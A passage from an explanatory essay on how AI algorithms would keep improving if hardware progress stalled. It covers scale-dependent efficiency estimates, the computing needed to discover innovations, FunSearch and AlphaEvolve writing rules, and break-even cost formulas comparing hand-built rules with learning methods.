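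A simple formula explains why the ratio grows. Suppose that the error above the lowest possible level falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is the computing used for training. The old method then needs more computing than the new one by a factor proportional to

C^(b/a − 1)

With hypothetical values of a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the exponent is 0.25. A training run with 10,000 times as much computing therefore makes the new method's advantage ten times as large, even with no further inventions. If C stops growing, the advantage stops growing too.

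Extrapolating to the amount of computing used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and a better division of computing between larger networks and more text account for 88% of the progress they could explain, again counted in doublings. Both changes help more in larger runs. The extrapolation is long, since their largest networks had 29 million weights, and a small error in a or b would change the result considerably.

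Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses these results to estimate progress with computing held constant. In a separate test, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained networks with each year's published methods on each year's public collection of text and compared them on easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, at a fixed 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient.

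| Estimate | Period | Computing per training run | Total gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 2017–2025 | growing as it did in reality | 21,400 | 7 months |
| Forethought | 2017–2025 | fixed at 10¹⁸ operations | 155 | 13 months |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | fixed at 10¹⁹ operations | 44 | 13 months |
| Hardware price-performance, at Barnett's rate | six years | not applicable | 5 | 32 months |

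The two estimates of 13 months agree partly by luck. Most of Forethought's gain comes from the switch to transformers, which was over before Patel and Han's period began. Most of Patel and Han's gain comes from data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Forethought reports that the transformer already gave a 28-fold gain at 10¹⁷ operations. Dividing 155 by 28 leaves at most a factor of 5.5 for everything else in eight years, or a doubling about every three years. On this evidence, a field with fixed computing power would progress slowly most of the time and occasionally jump.

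Both estimates also concern training runs that are tiny by current standards, and a stall might begin at 10²⁶ operations or more. Forethought argues that this difference in scale could make progress slower or faster than past rates suggest. It could be faster because each increase in computing makes new improvements worthwhile, and researchers who had just reached a new scale when growth stopped would have many left to find.

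Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that growing compute inflates estimates of algorithmic progress only modestly if companies measure progress from one year to the next, because compute has just one year to grow. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company can use the new algorithms to train a model with only the 10²⁵ operations it used in 2025. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson's conclusion depends on how companies actually measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

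### Finding improvements with a fixed budget

A stall could also make new algorithms harder to discover. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models and added up the computing reported in the papers that introduced them. Half would have been possible with no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight H100 chips. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computing, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

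Barnett's limits are far stricter than a stall, which would leave researchers with all the machines they already had. But his totals leave out failed experiments and the later, larger tests that convinced people an idea would still work in a bigger network. The computing used for a typical innovation has also been growing 2.5-fold a year.

Those larger tests matter because some good ideas look bad in small ones. Sanderson and colleagues tried sparse attention, which lets each word in a text draw on only some of the earlier words. It was roughly half as efficient as the standard method in a network of about 50 million weights, but nearly as efficient in one of 110 million. A laboratory with only the smaller network would have dropped the idea, much as someone who saw only LeCun's small artificial problems might have been discouraged from trying real digits.

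By contrast, three other changes together made the smaller network 3.5 times as efficient to train but the larger one only 1.8 times, even though Sanderson and colleagues classify them as improvements that help at any scale. Two sizes of network are too few to establish a trend, but the results do show why a fixed budget for experiments would slow research even if each finished innovation needed little computing.

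A halt in hardware progress would therefore probably slow learning methods considerably without stopping them. Hand-written rules would become competitive again only if the labor needed to write them fell faster than learning methods improved. That never happened in the 1980s, when experts and knowledge engineers had to do the work themselves.

### Language models that write rules

Language models can now do some of that work. In FunSearch, a system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2023, people write the outline of a solution and a program that scores attempts. A language model then writes many versions of the key function, the scoring program runs each one, and the best go back to the model as examples to improve on.

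In one test, items of different sizes arrived one at a time and the program had to pack them into as few bins as possible. A standard hand-written rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. On a test with 5,000 items, this rule used about 4% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while the best rule from FunSearch used less than 1% more. As a production rule, its strategy is roughly this:

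*If the item almost exactly fills a bin, then put it there; otherwise put it in a bin that will still have plenty of room.*

The new rule avoids leaving small gaps that no later item can fill. A knowledge engineer could have written it, but nobody had done so. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that renting the computing for such an experiment, using a freely available language model, would cost about $800 to $1,400.

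AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extends the method to whole programs. It produced a short formula for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. The formula favours machines on which a job would use up similar shares of the free processing power and memory, so that neither is left over without the other. This recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide. At Barnett's rate, hardware progress would provide the same gain in about ten days, but in a stall it might never do so.

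Google's engineers preferred the formula to a neural network for assigning the jobs because the formula performed better and was easier to understand, debug and install. Mycin's users had wanted readable rules for similar reasons. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the arithmetic for training Google's Gemini models, which reduced their training time by 1%, so program-writing can be used to make learning faster.

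Both systems need a program that can score thousands of attempts. A bin-packing program can count bins, but no such program existed for Mycin's prescriptions, on which even specialists disagreed. XCON falls between the two, because a program could check whether the parts in an order fit together, but only after somebody had collected the facts about each component. A language model removes much of the labour of writing rules, but people would still have to collect the facts nobody has recorded, which is part of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

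### The break-even price with cheap labour

In the earlier break-even example, a learner that needed 10¹⁵ operations became cheaper than a $1 million rule base once an operation cost less than 10⁻⁹ dollars. If a language model can write the rule base for $1,000, the break-even price falls to 10⁻¹² dollars per operation. With the same starting price of 10⁻⁷ dollars, halving every two years, the learner would become cheaper after 33 years instead of 13.

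But such a language model could not have existed at those prices. Training the model in FunSearch's cost estimate took roughly 10²³ operations, which would cost $100 billion even at 10⁻¹² dollars per operation. Rule-writing became cheap only after computing had become cheap enough to train general models on a huge scale.

At the present price of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ dollars, the learner's 10¹⁵ operations cost a fifth of a cent. Rules at $1,000 can compete with it only if the examples it learns from cost more than that. The price of computing still matters for larger tasks. Setting the two costs equal gives the largest learning program that is cheaper than the rules:

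N = cost of the rules / price per operation

The break-even point is 5 × 10²³ operations for a $1 million rule base and 5 × 10²⁰ for a $1,000 one. If a language model can write good rules for $1,000 instead of $1 million, rules would become cheaper than learning for tasks that take between those two amounts of computation to learn. A stall would fix the price per operation, but better algorithms could still reduce the number of operations needed for learning. If that number halved every 13 months, it would fall a thousandfold in about 11 years, and learning would again be cheaper for all of those tasks.

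Even this treats the $1,000 as a fixed cost of labour, when most of it pays for computing. Suppose the language model uses M operations to write the rules and people spend $W checking them. With p as the price of an operation, the learner is cheaper when

p × N < p × M + W

If nobody has to check the rules, p cancels and the condition is N < M. The choice then depends on which program needs fewer operations, and a stall in prices favours neither. Training the language model is an additional cost, about $200 million for 10²⁶ operations at the present price, which makes sense only because the same model does millions of other jobs.

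Rules also cost less to run than a language model. At Roodman and Bye's price of 0.04 cents a question, a language model can answer a million questions for $400, so a company that makes a million decisions a year would save little by replacing the model with rules. A company that makes a billion decisions a day would pay $400,000 a day for the model, but almost nothing to run a rule that takes a few thousand processor instructions. Falling prices would gradually make this saving less important, but it would last if hardware progress stalled. Hand-built rules would probably remain a specialised tool, while rules that language models write could spread to tasks with very many similar decisions and a reliable way to score them.
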